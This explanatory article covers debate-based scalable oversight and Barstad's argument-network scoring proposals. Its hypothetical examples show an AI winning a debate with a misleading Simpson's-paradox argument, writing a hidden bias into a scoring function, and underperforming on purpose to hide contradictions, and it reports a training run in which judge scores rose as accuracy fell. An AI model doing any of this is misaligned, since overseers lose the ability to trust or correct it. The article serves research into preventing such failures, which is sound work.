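# Restricting how AI debates are scored so that misleading conclusions cannot win

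## How a debate between AI systems is scored, and how a false conclusion can win

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's decision becomes the reward used to train them. Researchers hope that following an argument takes less ability than coming up with one, much as a jury with no training in chemistry can sometimes tell which of two expert witnesses has the better case. Debate is part of *scalable oversight*, research on how to keep supervision accurate when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

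The method depends on a rule that turns the debate into a number. An AI system trained on that number learns to argue for whatever answer scores well, even if it is false. Several proposals try to restrict the rule to prevent this while still rewarding arguments for true answers.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the game that later work builds on. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following instructions in ordinary language, for instance to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain equals the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

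In the running example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. An agent that drops its answer halfway, for example if Alice switches to Hawaii, loses. The judge sees only one line of objection and reply, not a full comparison of beaches, prices and weather. That line can stand in for all the others if each agent picks its strongest objection at every turn.

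Whether this rewards honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as an empirical question for each setting, and hope that where it holds, honesty will be the equilibrium. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The debaters train by self-play, in which copies of one model play each other repeatedly. The designers hope that this training settles near an equilibrium, which makes the equilibrium a natural first guess at how trained debaters will behave. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make before calling a debate-trained system safe. It requires that both debaters be honest at equilibrium and that debaters with realistic computing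 power can reach that equilibrium.

### How the false side wins

Truth affects the score only through the judge. The judge is instructed to reward truth, but the agents learn from the verdict, whatever the judge based it on.

In a hypothetical debate, two AI agents argue about which of two medical treatments gives a patient the better chance of recovery. Doctors graded every case as mild or severe before treating it, and gave most of the severe cases treatment A. The patients were otherwise alike. Both agents have the figures below, but the judge sees only what they cite.

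| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| Severe cases | 240 of 400 recover (60%) | 50 of 100 recover (50%) |
| All cases | 330 of 500 recover (66%) | 370 of 500 recover (74%) |

The true answer, which Alice defends, is A, because it does better for both mild and severe patients. Bob answers B and cites the bottom row, where B scores 74% and A scores 66% on equal numbers of patients. Alice replies with the two upper rows. Bob then argues that every patient is either mild or severe, so a treatment that did better in both groups would have to do better overall. Since A did worse overall, he says, Alice must have made a mistake. The inference is invalid (statisticians call the pattern Simpson's paradox), and Alice explains that A's total looks poor because more of the severe patients got A. But the judge has never had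 to think about weighted averages, so Bob's step looks like plain arithmetic and Alice's reply looks like an excuse. Bob wins without misquoting any figures.

Training now makes Bob's argument more likely. Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, so Alice also learns to answer B. An agent that went back to A would lose again, so neither has a reason to attack B, and arguing for the false answer is the equilibrium with this judge.

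Something like this drift occurs in real training runs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. In the runs without an opposing debater, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, a decline that could not be seen without the answer key. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer, as debate is supposed to do.

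However, judges sometimes choose the false side even when an opponent argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, each defended by a copy of Claude Opus 4.5. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the result does not show how often trained debaters, honest or dishonest, would win.

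### Scoring functions, soundness and completeness

A *scoring function* is the rule that computes a reward from the judge's answers and either an argument or a debate transcript. In the 2018 game, it records who won. Kenton and colleagues instead ask the judge model for its verdict eight times and score the first debater by the fraction of votes it wins. If the first debater wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. They also deduct points when a critique runs over a word limit. That deduction is an example of a *restriction*, a limit on what a scoring function may reward or on which scoring functions anyone may use.

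Changing the scoring function can change who wins even when the judge stays the same. The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 shows this. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels. Given six random bright pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other tried to mislead the judge.

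Under the looser of two scoring rules, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit. Under the stricter rule, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two named digits. With six pixels, the honest debater won 74.4% of games under the loose rule and 88.9% under the strict one. The gap was wider with four pixels, at 59.7% and 85.2%. Having committed to one digit, the liar could no longer steer the judge towards whichever error the judge was most likely to make.

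One restriction in the same experiment, which let debaters reveal only bright pixels, probably helped some lies win. The lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and the paper gives this restriction as the likely reason. An honest debater could not show that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

A scoring function should be both sound and complete. *Soundness* means that no argument for a false conclusion earns a high score, except with small probability. *Completeness* means that every true conclusion in the intended range has some argument that earns a high score. Neither property is enough alone, because a function that gives every argument zero is sound and one that gives every argument full marks is complete, but neither function helps anyone tell true conclusions from false ones.

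Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the definitions in a form precise enough for proofs. Debater $A$ argues that the answer to question $x$ is yes and debater $B$ argues that it is no. A procedure $V$, the verifier, reads both sides' messages and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The protocol has completeness $c$ and soundness $s$ if

- when the true answer is yes, honest $A$ gets $V$ to output 1 with probability at least $c$, whatever $B$ does;
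- when the true answer is no, honest $B$ holds the probability that $V$ outputs 1 to at most $s$, whatever $A$ does;

where $1 \geq c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s \geq 0$. The scorer that rejects everything has $c = 0$ and the one that accepts everything has $s = 1$, so the inequality excludes both. It also excludes a coin toss, which has $c = s = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

A modest gap between $c$ and $s$ is enough in theory, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With $c = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$, the majority of 101 independent runs accepts a true yes about 98% of the time and a false one about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent between runs. The judge in the treatment debate does not err at random and would fall for Bob's inference in every run, so taking the majority verdict would not correct the error.

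Failures of the two properties also differ in how much harm they do and how easily designers notice them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas failing to reward a right one only misses a chance to teach it. On that view soundness comes first, although a scorer that fails to reward right answers often enough leaves nothing to train on. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can justify the admission, but they worry about the balance. Designers will notice if agents plead ignorance all the time, but they may never find out that an agent should have pleaded ignorance if its opponent could not show it.

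The formal version represents the human with an *oracle*, a source of answers that the debaters and the verifier can query but cannot inspect. In the 2023 model, the oracle covers human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. Human raters answer the verifier's queries, while the debaters rely on what they have learned about how people would answer.

The model defines the true answer to a question as the one a stated procedure would return if it could consult the oracle without limit. A proof of soundness therefore guarantees that an argument can win only if patient and extensive human judgement would have endorsed its conclusion. If human judgement is wrong about some step, the conclusion may be false even though the theorem holds. For example, Bob's argument passes if the oracle wrongly accepts that a treatment that does better in both groups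 must do better overall. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list good human input as a separate assumption, which the debate protocol cannot itself ensure.

### What can be restricted

Proposals for keeping false conclusions from winning differ in which part of the scoring they restrict.

A scoring function can give zero to any argument that lacks an approved form, however persuasive the judge finds it. In the treatment debate, it might accept only patterns of inference that reviewers had already examined in the abstract, apart from the numbers and from Bob. In the LessWrong essay *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Tor Økland Barstad proposes such strict rules for arguments split into small steps, with a model predicting how human reviewers would answer questions about each step. In game theorists' models of persuasion, the listener announces a persuasion rule, which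 states beforehand what evidence will lead to acceptance.

The debaters' rewards can change even if the judge answers exactly the same questions. Irving and colleagues noticed that an all-or-nothing reward tempts a losing debater to gamble, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight, and that misleading statements may be one way to gamble. They suggest letting the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of it, so that Alice has a reason to avoid gambles that lower her expected score. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using complexity theory to design rewards under which a false claim loses on average, even when neither debater can find the flaw in the argument for it.

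Designers might want AI systems to help write the scoring function, since a system that understands human error well could identify when people are hard to fool. But a system that favours one conclusion could write a function that rewards only that conclusion. For example, the rule "The treatment with the higher overall recovery rate wins" is short and looks impartial, but it makes Bob win. Barstad would let AI systems propose only functions assembled from a kit designed by humans. He would also have other systems search for what he calls wiggle room, the possibility of high-scoring arguments with contradictory conclusions.

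Doubts that any of this suffices date from the method's introduction. Irving and colleagues warned that a sophisticated argument may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and that the debater would first have to convince the judge that those concepts are sound, "which might prove to be impossible". In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied their paper, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that people might be poor judges even after the agents have narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts on which they disagree.

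## The case for strict scoring rules tested by searching for contradictions

Tor Økland Barstad doubts the common claim that a superintelligent AI could persuade people of anything. He thinks that depends on the rules the AI has to follow. Magicians can fool even other magicians, but their tricks rely on a fairly small number of techniques. Someone who knew those techniques could block most tricks by banning cards, supplying the cup and the ball, and filming everything in slow motion. Barstad argues that people's mistakes in judging arguments also follow patterns, as do their correct judgements, so a strict enough scoring function might reward only the kinds of argument that people judge well. Designers would test whether a function is strict enough by rewarding AI systems for earning high scores for contradictory conclusions and seeing if any succeed.

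Barstad posted this proposal on the forum LessWrong, and nobody has built it. It is part of *AGI-assisted Alignment*, his series on whether people who already had a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could use it to get one with the right goals, and he does not intend it for current AI systems. He offers it partly as a contingency plan and partly as an extra check for developers who think they have already solved the problem. In the first post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he says he does not claim to have a watertight plan.

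### Splitting an argument into reviewable steps

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* is an unfinished draft that Barstad has marked as outdated. Factored cognition is research on splitting a hard thinking task into small pieces that different people can do separately. The draft develops the scheme by fixing a bad idea, which is to ask a superintelligent AI for mathematical proofs and have mathematicians check them. That would give the AI a direct way to manipulate the mathematicians, and some proofs might take longer than a lifetime to check.

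Barstad's first repair is to show the proofs to a model that predicts what the mathematicians would answer. His second is to break each proof into steps that a person could review in one sitting, preferably in 3 to 30 minutes. Small steps make the predictions easier to test, because people can review a sample and the designers can compare the reviewers' answers with the model's. Small steps also make it possible to score a proof that nobody could read in full.

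Other rigorous arguments can be treated the same way as proofs by writing them as argument networks. Each node holds either an assumption or one inference from stated assumptions to a conclusion. Two nodes are linked when the conclusion of one is an assumption of the other, and the network records these links in a form that a program can follow. The statements read like ordinary sentences, but the AI that writes them has to explain unclear terms and mark what each pronoun refers to.

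In the earlier example of two medical treatments, A is the better treatment, although B has the higher overall recovery rate. Networks for the two answers might look like this, with invented figures for the share of reviewers the model predicts will agree.

| Node | Content | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Assumption: among mild cases, 90% recovered on A and 80% on B | 99.5% |
| A2 | Assumption: among severe cases, 60% recovered on A and 50% on B | 99.5% |
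| A3 | Assumption: patients with the same grade were otherwise alike | 97% |
| A4 | From A1 and A3: a mild patient has a better chance on A | 98% |
| A5 | From A2 and A3: a severe patient has a better chance on A | 98% |
| A6 | From A4 and A5: since every patient is mild or severe, any patient has a better chance on A | 99% |
| B1 | Assumption: of 500 patients on each treatment, 74% recovered on B and 66% on A | 99.5% |
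| B2 | From B1: a patient has a better chance on B | 93% |

Reviewers see one node at a time, with whatever explanation it needs. They do not have to know what the whole network argues for, and Barstad would prefer that they didn't. This is a large change from debate. Bob won the treatment debate partly because his argument made Alice's correct reply sound like an excuse, but a reviewer who sees only node A6 would not have heard that argument.

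The reviewers can say more than yes or no. They might report that they expect to be wrong at most 1% of the time when they feel this sure, or that they trust one node more than another. The model can also predict what people would answer when encouraged to think carefully, for instance after being reminded of common errors in that type of step. Barstad allows the model to be uncertain, and sometimes to make no prediction, but not to be overconfident or biased.

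### Questions about each step, and whose answers count

Besides agreement, the scoring function can use predicted answers to questions about how a step is written and whether it follows the rules. Barstad's examples include whether a step contains exactly one inference, which of two definitions is more ambiguous, and whether a step breaks a rule that the reviewer has just read. Another example is whether an argument relies on any assumption missing from its list. This last question would help with node B2, which relies on the unstated assumption that the two groups of patients were equally ill. A reviewer inclined to accept B2 might still notice the omission when asked to look for it.

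A program can measure some properties directly instead of predicting them. The function could penalise long steps, deeply nested clauses or rare vocabulary, or reject steps that contain diagrams. Barstad would keep such a rule only if it made contradictory conclusions harder to support.

Barstad would have the function give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and he proposes to find them without first knowing which conclusions are true. Since the model predicts how particular reviewers answer, AI systems can search for sets of steps that one reviewer would accept but that together imply a contradiction. A reviewer gets more weight if such sets are hard to find, unless that is only because the reviewer answers "I don't know" to everything.

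Even careful reviewers sometimes accept a bad step, but their rare objections may still be informative. Suppose fewer than 0.1% of them object to a typical step, but 1% object to a particular one. Almost all of them still accept that step, but it draws objections at more than ten times the usual rate. If banning steps with this pattern removes contradictions, the scoring function can ban them. However, relying on a very small group of reviewers leaves designers with fewer people on whom to test the model's predictions.

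A stricter function also limits the form of the steps. Barstad suggests that designers list what they allow, since a list of forbidden tricks may be incomplete. Each entry on the list is a template, a fixed form of words with a few blanks, and any network with a step that fits no template scores zero. In his toy template, a thing belongs to one category and everything in that category belongs to a second, so the thing belongs to the second. For example, Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. Barstad prefers a short list of templates that restrict wording but apply to many subjects.

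Templates don't stop anyone from starting with a false assumption. To fit B2 into the category template, an AI would have to write that treatment B has the higher overall recovery rate, that every treatment with the higher overall recovery rate gives a patient the better chance, and that B therefore does. This inference is valid, but the second statement is false, and reviewers can now judge it separately as a general claim. Anyone who can think of a counterexample is more likely to catch the mistake there than in the original step, which left the assumption unstated.

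### Scoring the whole network

The function then has to combine the nodes' scores into a score for the network. Barstad sketches an algorithm for this but doesn't give a finished one. It first uses the information about each node to estimate the probability that the node is correct. It then estimates which nodes would tend to fail together, and runs many simulated rounds in which nodes fail at random according to those estimates. The network's score is the share of rounds in which the surviving nodes are still enough to reach the conclusion.

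For example, suppose that a conclusion rests on a chain of 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and that they fail independently. The whole chain survives in a share

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

of the rounds. If a second, independent chain of the same length leads to the same conclusion, at least one of the two survives in a share

$$1 - (1 - 0.82)^2 \approx 0.97.$$

But if the second chain only rewords the first, both fail in the same rounds and the figure stays at 0.82. A function that treated the two chains as independent would reward an AI for padding its network with paraphrases.

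The method penalises long chains of reasoning and rewards conclusions that have several kinds of support. But the probabilities still come from predicted human answers, so if nearly all reviewers wrongly accept a step, the function will treat it as reliable in nearly every round.

### Wiggle room and reach

Barstad wants to determine by experiment whether all these rules are strict enough, and he defines two quantities to do so. A scoring function has *wiggle room* if AI systems can build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions. Its *reach* is the range of questions on which they can build a high-scoring network for at least one answer.

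The relation between the two is easier to see in symbols. Let $h(x)$ be the highest score that any available AI can obtain for a network concluding $x$, and let $t$ be the score that counts as high. Then there is

- wiggle room on $x$ if $h(x) \geq t$ **and** $h(\neg x) \geq t$;
- reach on $x$ if $h(x) \geq t$ **or** $h(\neg x) \geq t$.

A question with wiggle room is therefore always within reach, and a function with no reach has no wiggle room either.

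Both quantities are weaker than soundness and completeness, the properties designers ultimately want. A perfectly sound scoring function has no wiggle room, because either $x$ or $\neg x$ is false and the false one cannot score highly. But a function that consistently supports the false answer also has no wiggle room, and it is unsound. A complete function reaches every question in the intended range, but a function can also reach them all by supporting only wrong answers. However, designers can measure Barstad's two quantities without an answer key.

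To measure wiggle room, designers ask an AI for the best network it can build for $x$ and, in a separate request, the best one for $\neg x$. They reward the AI according to each network's score. An AI that only maximizes its score has no reason to hold back on either request, whichever answer is true. If it can fool the reviewers about anything, it will produce two high-scoring networks that contradict each other, and the designers will know that the scoring function is bad even if they can't tell which network contains the error.

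Ordinary debate training would not have revealed the problem in the treatment debate. Once Alice and Bob had both learned to answer B, nothing in the scores suggested that the judge had made a mistake. Under Barstad's arrangement, the designers would also have rewarded a network for making the best case for A. If the networks arguing for A and B had both scored highly, the designers would have learned that their scoring function could not tell the answers apart. Barstad calls this failing visibly. As far as he knows, debate has no equivalent mechanism.

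Designers can also look for contradictions by having one AI try to extend another's network until it supports a second conclusion that contradicts the first. Identical nodes merge, so steps in the original network can help reveal the contradiction. A third AI can then try the same with the extended network. When a full search would require too many resources, AI systems could bet on the scores they would be able to reach, under rules that penalize overconfident bets.

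Wiggle room also varies by degree, and in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad suggests measuring it by counting how many steps an AI needs to reach a contradiction. If a new rule raises the number from 10 to 10,000, reviewers are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled.

### A worked example

Suppose the function for the treatment networks passes a network if the predicted agreement with every node is at or above some threshold, and fails it otherwise. Whether a network passes then depends on the node with the lowest predicted agreement, which is A3 at 97% for treatment A and B2 at 93% for treatment B. The example assumes that no AI can find a better network for either answer.

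| Threshold | Network for A | Network for B | Wiggle room | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | passes | passes | yes | yes |
| 95% | passes | fails | no | yes |
| 99% | fails | fails | no | no |

At a 90% threshold, two contradictory conclusions pass, which shows designers that the threshold is too loose. At 95%, only the true conclusion passes. At 99%, there is no wiggle room because nothing passes. Barstad measures both wiggle room and reach because minimising wiggle room alone would favour the strictest threshold, which makes the function useless. He expects that designers will sometimes have to give up some reach to reduce wiggle room. They may be able to achieve both goals in mathematics and computer science, where terms have precise meanings, but perhaps not in other fields.

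The 95% threshold works here because reviewers are more likely to accept the true network's weakest node than the false network's. If the model had predicted 98% agreement with B2, a threshold of 97.5% would have passed only the network for B. Wiggle room would again be zero, but the consistent function would give the wrong answer. Barstad acknowledges that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy function.

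His other rules aim to push agreement with B2 further below agreement with A3. A reviewer who knows about Simpson's paradox will reject B2 but has no particular reason to reject A3. If the function counted only the reviewers who are hardest to fool, agreement with B2 might fall from 93% to 40% while agreement with A3 stayed near 97%. The function could then use any threshold between those figures. It would also need to stay free of contradictions across many questions, including a large number whose answers the designers can check.

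### When AI systems propose the scoring function

There are too many possible rules, weights and templates for people to search by hand, so Barstad would have AI systems propose scoring functions. A proposal earns more points if it has less wiggle room and enough reach. Proposing functions is a separate task from building networks, and a builder still earns its points by getting a high score however it can.

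Searching for contradictions would not catch an AI that wrote its favourite conclusions into the scoring function, since such a function can be as consistent as one that rewards rigorous arguments. In the extreme case, an AI could propose itself as the scoring function and approve any consistent set of beliefs it wanted people to hold.

Barstad analysed the problem in a reply to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubted that the scheme could work if the people involved lacked the expertise to judge the steps. He distinguished four properties that a scoring function might have:

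- **Low wiggle room** ($L$): AI systems cannot build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions.
- **Reliance on regularities in good human judgement** ($R$): the function reliably picks out the human evaluations that are correct, without letting bad ones through.
- **Intelligence** ($I$): the function itself reasons about the subject and works out which conclusions to favour.
- **Hard-coded bias** ($H$): someone has written a preference for particular conclusions into the function.

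Designers want $R$. What they can test for is $L$, if they are good enough at training AI systems to search for contradictions. Barstad assumes that the properties are related as follows:

$$R \Rightarrow L, \qquad L \not\Rightarrow R, \qquad L \Rightarrow (R \lor I \lor H).$$

The first implication holds because steps that people judge correctly cannot lead from true assumptions to contradictory conclusions. The second formula means that a function can be consistent for bad reasons. Under the third, intelligence and bias are the only bad reasons. If designers can rule out both, a function with low wiggle room must rely on good human judgement, so their test for $L$ also tests for $R$.

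The third implication needs a minimum reach, which Barstad does require, because a function that rejects every network has low wiggle room without being intelligent or biased. The list may also be incomplete, because human errors might be consistent with one another, and then a function could avoid contradictions by relying on bad judgements.

### Restrictions on the proposed functions

To keep intelligence and bias out of the functions that AI systems write, Barstad restricts what the systems can build them from. Human designers might let the AI choose only a few numbers, such as the agreement threshold, or give it a partly written program with gaps to fill.

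One of Barstad's examples shows what the limits are supposed to prevent. P versus NP is the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, written P≠NP. Suppose that an AI wants people to believe the opposite, P=NP. It proposes a scoring function that deducts points for each step where the predicted answer to "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" is yes. This lowers the scores of networks for P≠NP but not of networks for P=NP, so the function may have no wiggle room on the question and yet support only the answer that the AI prefers.

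#### Short source code

Barstad would cap the length of a function's source code and award points for keeping it short. A short function has no room to reason about the subject or to store preferences about many different conclusions. It still needs predictions of what people would say about each step, but it gets these from an outside model, whose code does not count towards the limit.

A single biased line is short, though, so a cap on length might not exclude it. Barstad relies on competition to do that. He imagines two programmers writing a function that computes the area of a square. They earn points for accuracy and brevity, and the tests cover only squares with sides between 3.2 and 4.77. One of them also wants the function to return an area of 43 for a square with sides of 10. The tests would never catch this, but the programmer needs extra code for that case and so loses to the rival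 who just multiplies the side by itself.

The deduction for P≠NP also adds code. Whether it helps depends on the rest of the function. If the general rules allow networks for only one of the two answers, the deduction either changes nothing or blocks the one answer that could be supported, which reduces the function's reach. A rival who leaves it out then does better. But if the general rules allow networks for both answers, the deduction removes a contradiction, and adding it could be easier than finding a better general rule.

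Barstad replies that a function has to avoid contradictions across a huge range of claims. A good general rule removes many more contradictions than a line about P≠NP, which removes only one. He compares the deceptive function to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons. Such a bowl is usually harder to design than one that never leaks, and the deceptive AI needs it to be easier. He would also let competitors challenge a function by showing that they can simplify it while changing only a small fraction of its conclusions, a challenge that the deduction for P≠NP would fail.

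He acknowledges that pressure for short code sometimes works badly and can even force a program to fit its test cases too closely.

#### Limited lists of questions

The deduction also depends on a very specific question. Barstad would let functions use only questions from a human-written list, which would not include one about P≠NP. He also suggests limiting how many questions a function can use, for example to 40 for any one step. A function with few questions should use them to check for general faults such as ambiguity and missing assumptions, because those questions remove the most contradictions.

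If humans cannot write a good enough list of questions, AI systems could propose some, and the outside model would predict what reviewers think of them. This gives three levels of question. Suppose a node states that 4 is a prime number. The first question is whether the statement is true. The second concerns the node, such as whether it is clear how to interpret the statement. The third concerns the second question, such as whether it seems aimed at a narrow topic. The function could use a new question only if reviewers would rank it at least as highly as the human-written ones for generality and clarity.

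A question can look general and still favour one side. P≠NP implies that certain fast algorithms do not exist, so a function could disadvantage it by deducting points whenever a step concludes that something does not exist. Reviewers might see nothing suspicious in such a rule. But mathematicians often prove that something does not exist, such as a largest prime number, so the rule would also limit the conclusions the function could support across much of mathematics. A competing function without the rule would probably beat it.

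#### Separated subroutines

Barstad would also divide the scoring function into parts that receive different information. The part that scores a single node is given nothing about the rest of the network. It may not even receive the node's text, only which template the node uses and how reviewers would answer the permitted questions. The part that scores the whole network receives the links and the nodes' scores, but not the nodes' contents.

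For node A4, the first part might receive the template number, a predicted agreement of 98% and a 2% chance that a reviewer would call the wording ambiguous. None of these inputs reveals that the node is about medicine. A programmer who wanted to favour treatment B could not write that preference into the function, because no part of it has information about which treatment the network supports.

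Designers can check the separation by asking other AI systems to guess the network's conclusion from what each part receives. If they guess better than chance from one part's input, that part is receiving too much information.

#### Steps stripped of their topic

Some rules may need more information about a step than its template and a few predicted answers. Barstad would therefore have separate programs rewrite the step's contents before the scoring function receives them. In the inference about Socrates, such a program could replace "Socrates", "human" and "mortal" with arbitrary labels. The scoring function could still check that the categories match, without any information about what they are.

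AI systems would also compete to write these programs. A program would score well if it were simple, hid the topic from other AI systems and left enough information to score the argument properly. The last two aims conflict. An inference keeps its logical form when its terms are replaced with arbitrary labels, but nobody can tell from those labels whether a premise such as "all humans are mortal" is true. The outside model has to judge that by predicting the answers of reviewers who see the real words. Hiding the topic therefore prevents bias in the scoring function, but does not protect against bias in the outside model.

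### Testing the restrictions

Each restriction is meant to make intelligence and bias harder to use than good human judgement. Designers could be wrong about that, so Barstad proposes to test it by searching for contradictions again, this time checking whether two functions that both satisfy the restrictions can support contradictory conclusions.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of functions that the restrictions permit. For some claim $x$, the designers ask AI systems to find

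1. a function $S_1$ in $\mathcal{A}$ with low wiggle room, and a network for $x$ to which $S_1$ gives a high score;
2. a function $S_2$ in $\mathcal{A}$ with low wiggle room, and a network for $\neg x$ to which $S_2$ gives a high score.

If the designers find two permitted functions that support contradictory conclusions, at least one of those functions supports a false conclusion even though it never contradicts itself. The restrictions have then failed, and satisfying them is not enough reason to trust a function.

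Searching for contradictions works well on the P≠NP example. If the restrictions are loose enough to permit a deduction of P≠NP, they will also permit a deduction of P=NP, which contradicts it.

| | Best network for P=NP | Best network for P≠NP | Wiggle room within the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$: deducts points for steps concluding P≠NP | high score | low score | no |
| $S_2$: deducts points for steps concluding P=NP | low score | high score | no |

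Neither function looks faulty alone, but together they show that the restrictions let an author choose the answer. If people can express one preference with a kit, they can usually express the opposite just as easily. A deceptive function could escape the test only if the kit allowed its bias but not the opposite one. Barstad thinks it unlikely that many different restrictions would all fail in the same direction, and would take agreement among them as evidence that they work.

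He predicts that if his assumptions are right, the best-scoring functions should support the same conclusions, and should agree more closely as the restrictions get stricter. They should agree most closely under the restrictions designers trust most. If functions that get every checkable question right disagree about questions that nobody can check, the assumptions are wrong.

Designers can add tests with known answers. For example, if a network's conclusion is that a program will give a certain output, the designers can run the program to check. They can also ask for predictions about existing experiments whose results the AI systems have not seen. In these tests, the builders should not be penalized for a false conclusion that scores well, because a successful deception reveals a fault in the scoring function. The AI that proposed the function should be penalized instead.

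The same search can also test the choice of kit. Designers who are unsure how long the code should be, or which templates to permit, could define a set of possible kits and look for contradictions between functions made with different kits. If contradictions remain rare however the kits differ, several independent rules may each be enough to exclude false conclusions. Designers can add further levels in the same way, but each level needs more computation, and they still have to choose what to vary at the highest one.

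### What Barstad leaves open

The tests depend on AI systems that try to maximise their score on every request. An AI that wanted people to believe P=NP could build an excellent network for it, then do poorly on purpose when asked for P≠NP, and the designers would see no wiggle room. Barstad hopes that competitors would expose the contradiction to gain points, so one capable system that always tries its best might be enough. He does not explain how to obtain such a system. He says in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* that it would be trivial with unlimited ability to train AI systems, but that he does not know how hard it would be in practice and under time pressure. Training might also produce systems that do well on most requests without trying hard on every one.

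Barstad also assumes that designers can obtain accurate and unbiased models of human reviewers. These models would have to predict how people would react to steps written by a superintelligent AI, but showing people those steps may be dangerous. He says that around half of his thinking concerns this kind of dilemma. He would first test the models on steps written by humans, and later have a few people review AI-written steps while cut off from the internet and the system's operators. He would also compare several models built on different principles and rely only on predictions that match across them.

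Where no test is safe, he would have AI systems bet against each other on what reviewers would answer. He would reward short prediction programs for the same reason he rewards short scoring functions. He accepts that the systems might be able to guess which predictions nobody will check.

For the scheme to work, it must also be possible to split arguments for useful conclusions into steps that people can judge separately. Barstad does not think this is guaranteed, but he is cautiously optimistic because an AI could search many possible arguments for the few that split well. He suggests exploring the method alongside other methods.

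Finally, the operators would have to keep the AI contained throughout. The system would need to be at roughly human level or above to build the networks, and the operators would have to avoid reading its output or running its programs on any computer with an outside connection. Barstad compares his proposal to geoengineering, which researchers can study as a speculative response to global warming without giving up on cutting emissions. He thinks his methods have good odds of working in theory but not necessarily in practice. Developers may lack the time and computing power, and containing such a system is partly a social and organisational problem.

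## The case for payoffs that make false claims lose

Barstad would test by experiment whether a scoring function lets false conclusions win, while other researchers want to prove beforehand that it doesn't. They put few limits on what the debaters may say and instead design the game's moves and payoffs so that a debater who defends a false claim loses on average. Their proofs use computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Each proof holds only under certain conditions, and much of the work since 2018 has gone into replacing those that no real AI system could meet.

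### Debaters with unlimited computing power

To prove anything about debate, Irving and colleagues had to replace the human judge with something they could define exactly. They chose an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, this judge can answer only the questions that it can solve itself. If Alice may show it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, it can answer harder questions still. Alice then wins if she has a statement $x$ such that the judge $H$ sides with her on question $q$ whatever statement $y$ Bob replies with:

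$$\exists x\, \forall y \;\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Each additional move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

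One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards, Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. They keep halving until Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge checks it (91 is 7 times 13). This takes at most seven halvings for a hundred numbers, and only 300 for all the numbers with up to 300 binary digits. If Alice gives the right count at the start, Bob has no false count to point to and she wins.

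However, Bob has to know which half is false, so he must count the primes in each. For numbers of up to $n$ binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. With 300 digits, that is more than $10^{45}$ steps, too many for any computer to finish. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. It shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but a debater with limited computing power might still lose to a lie he could not find.

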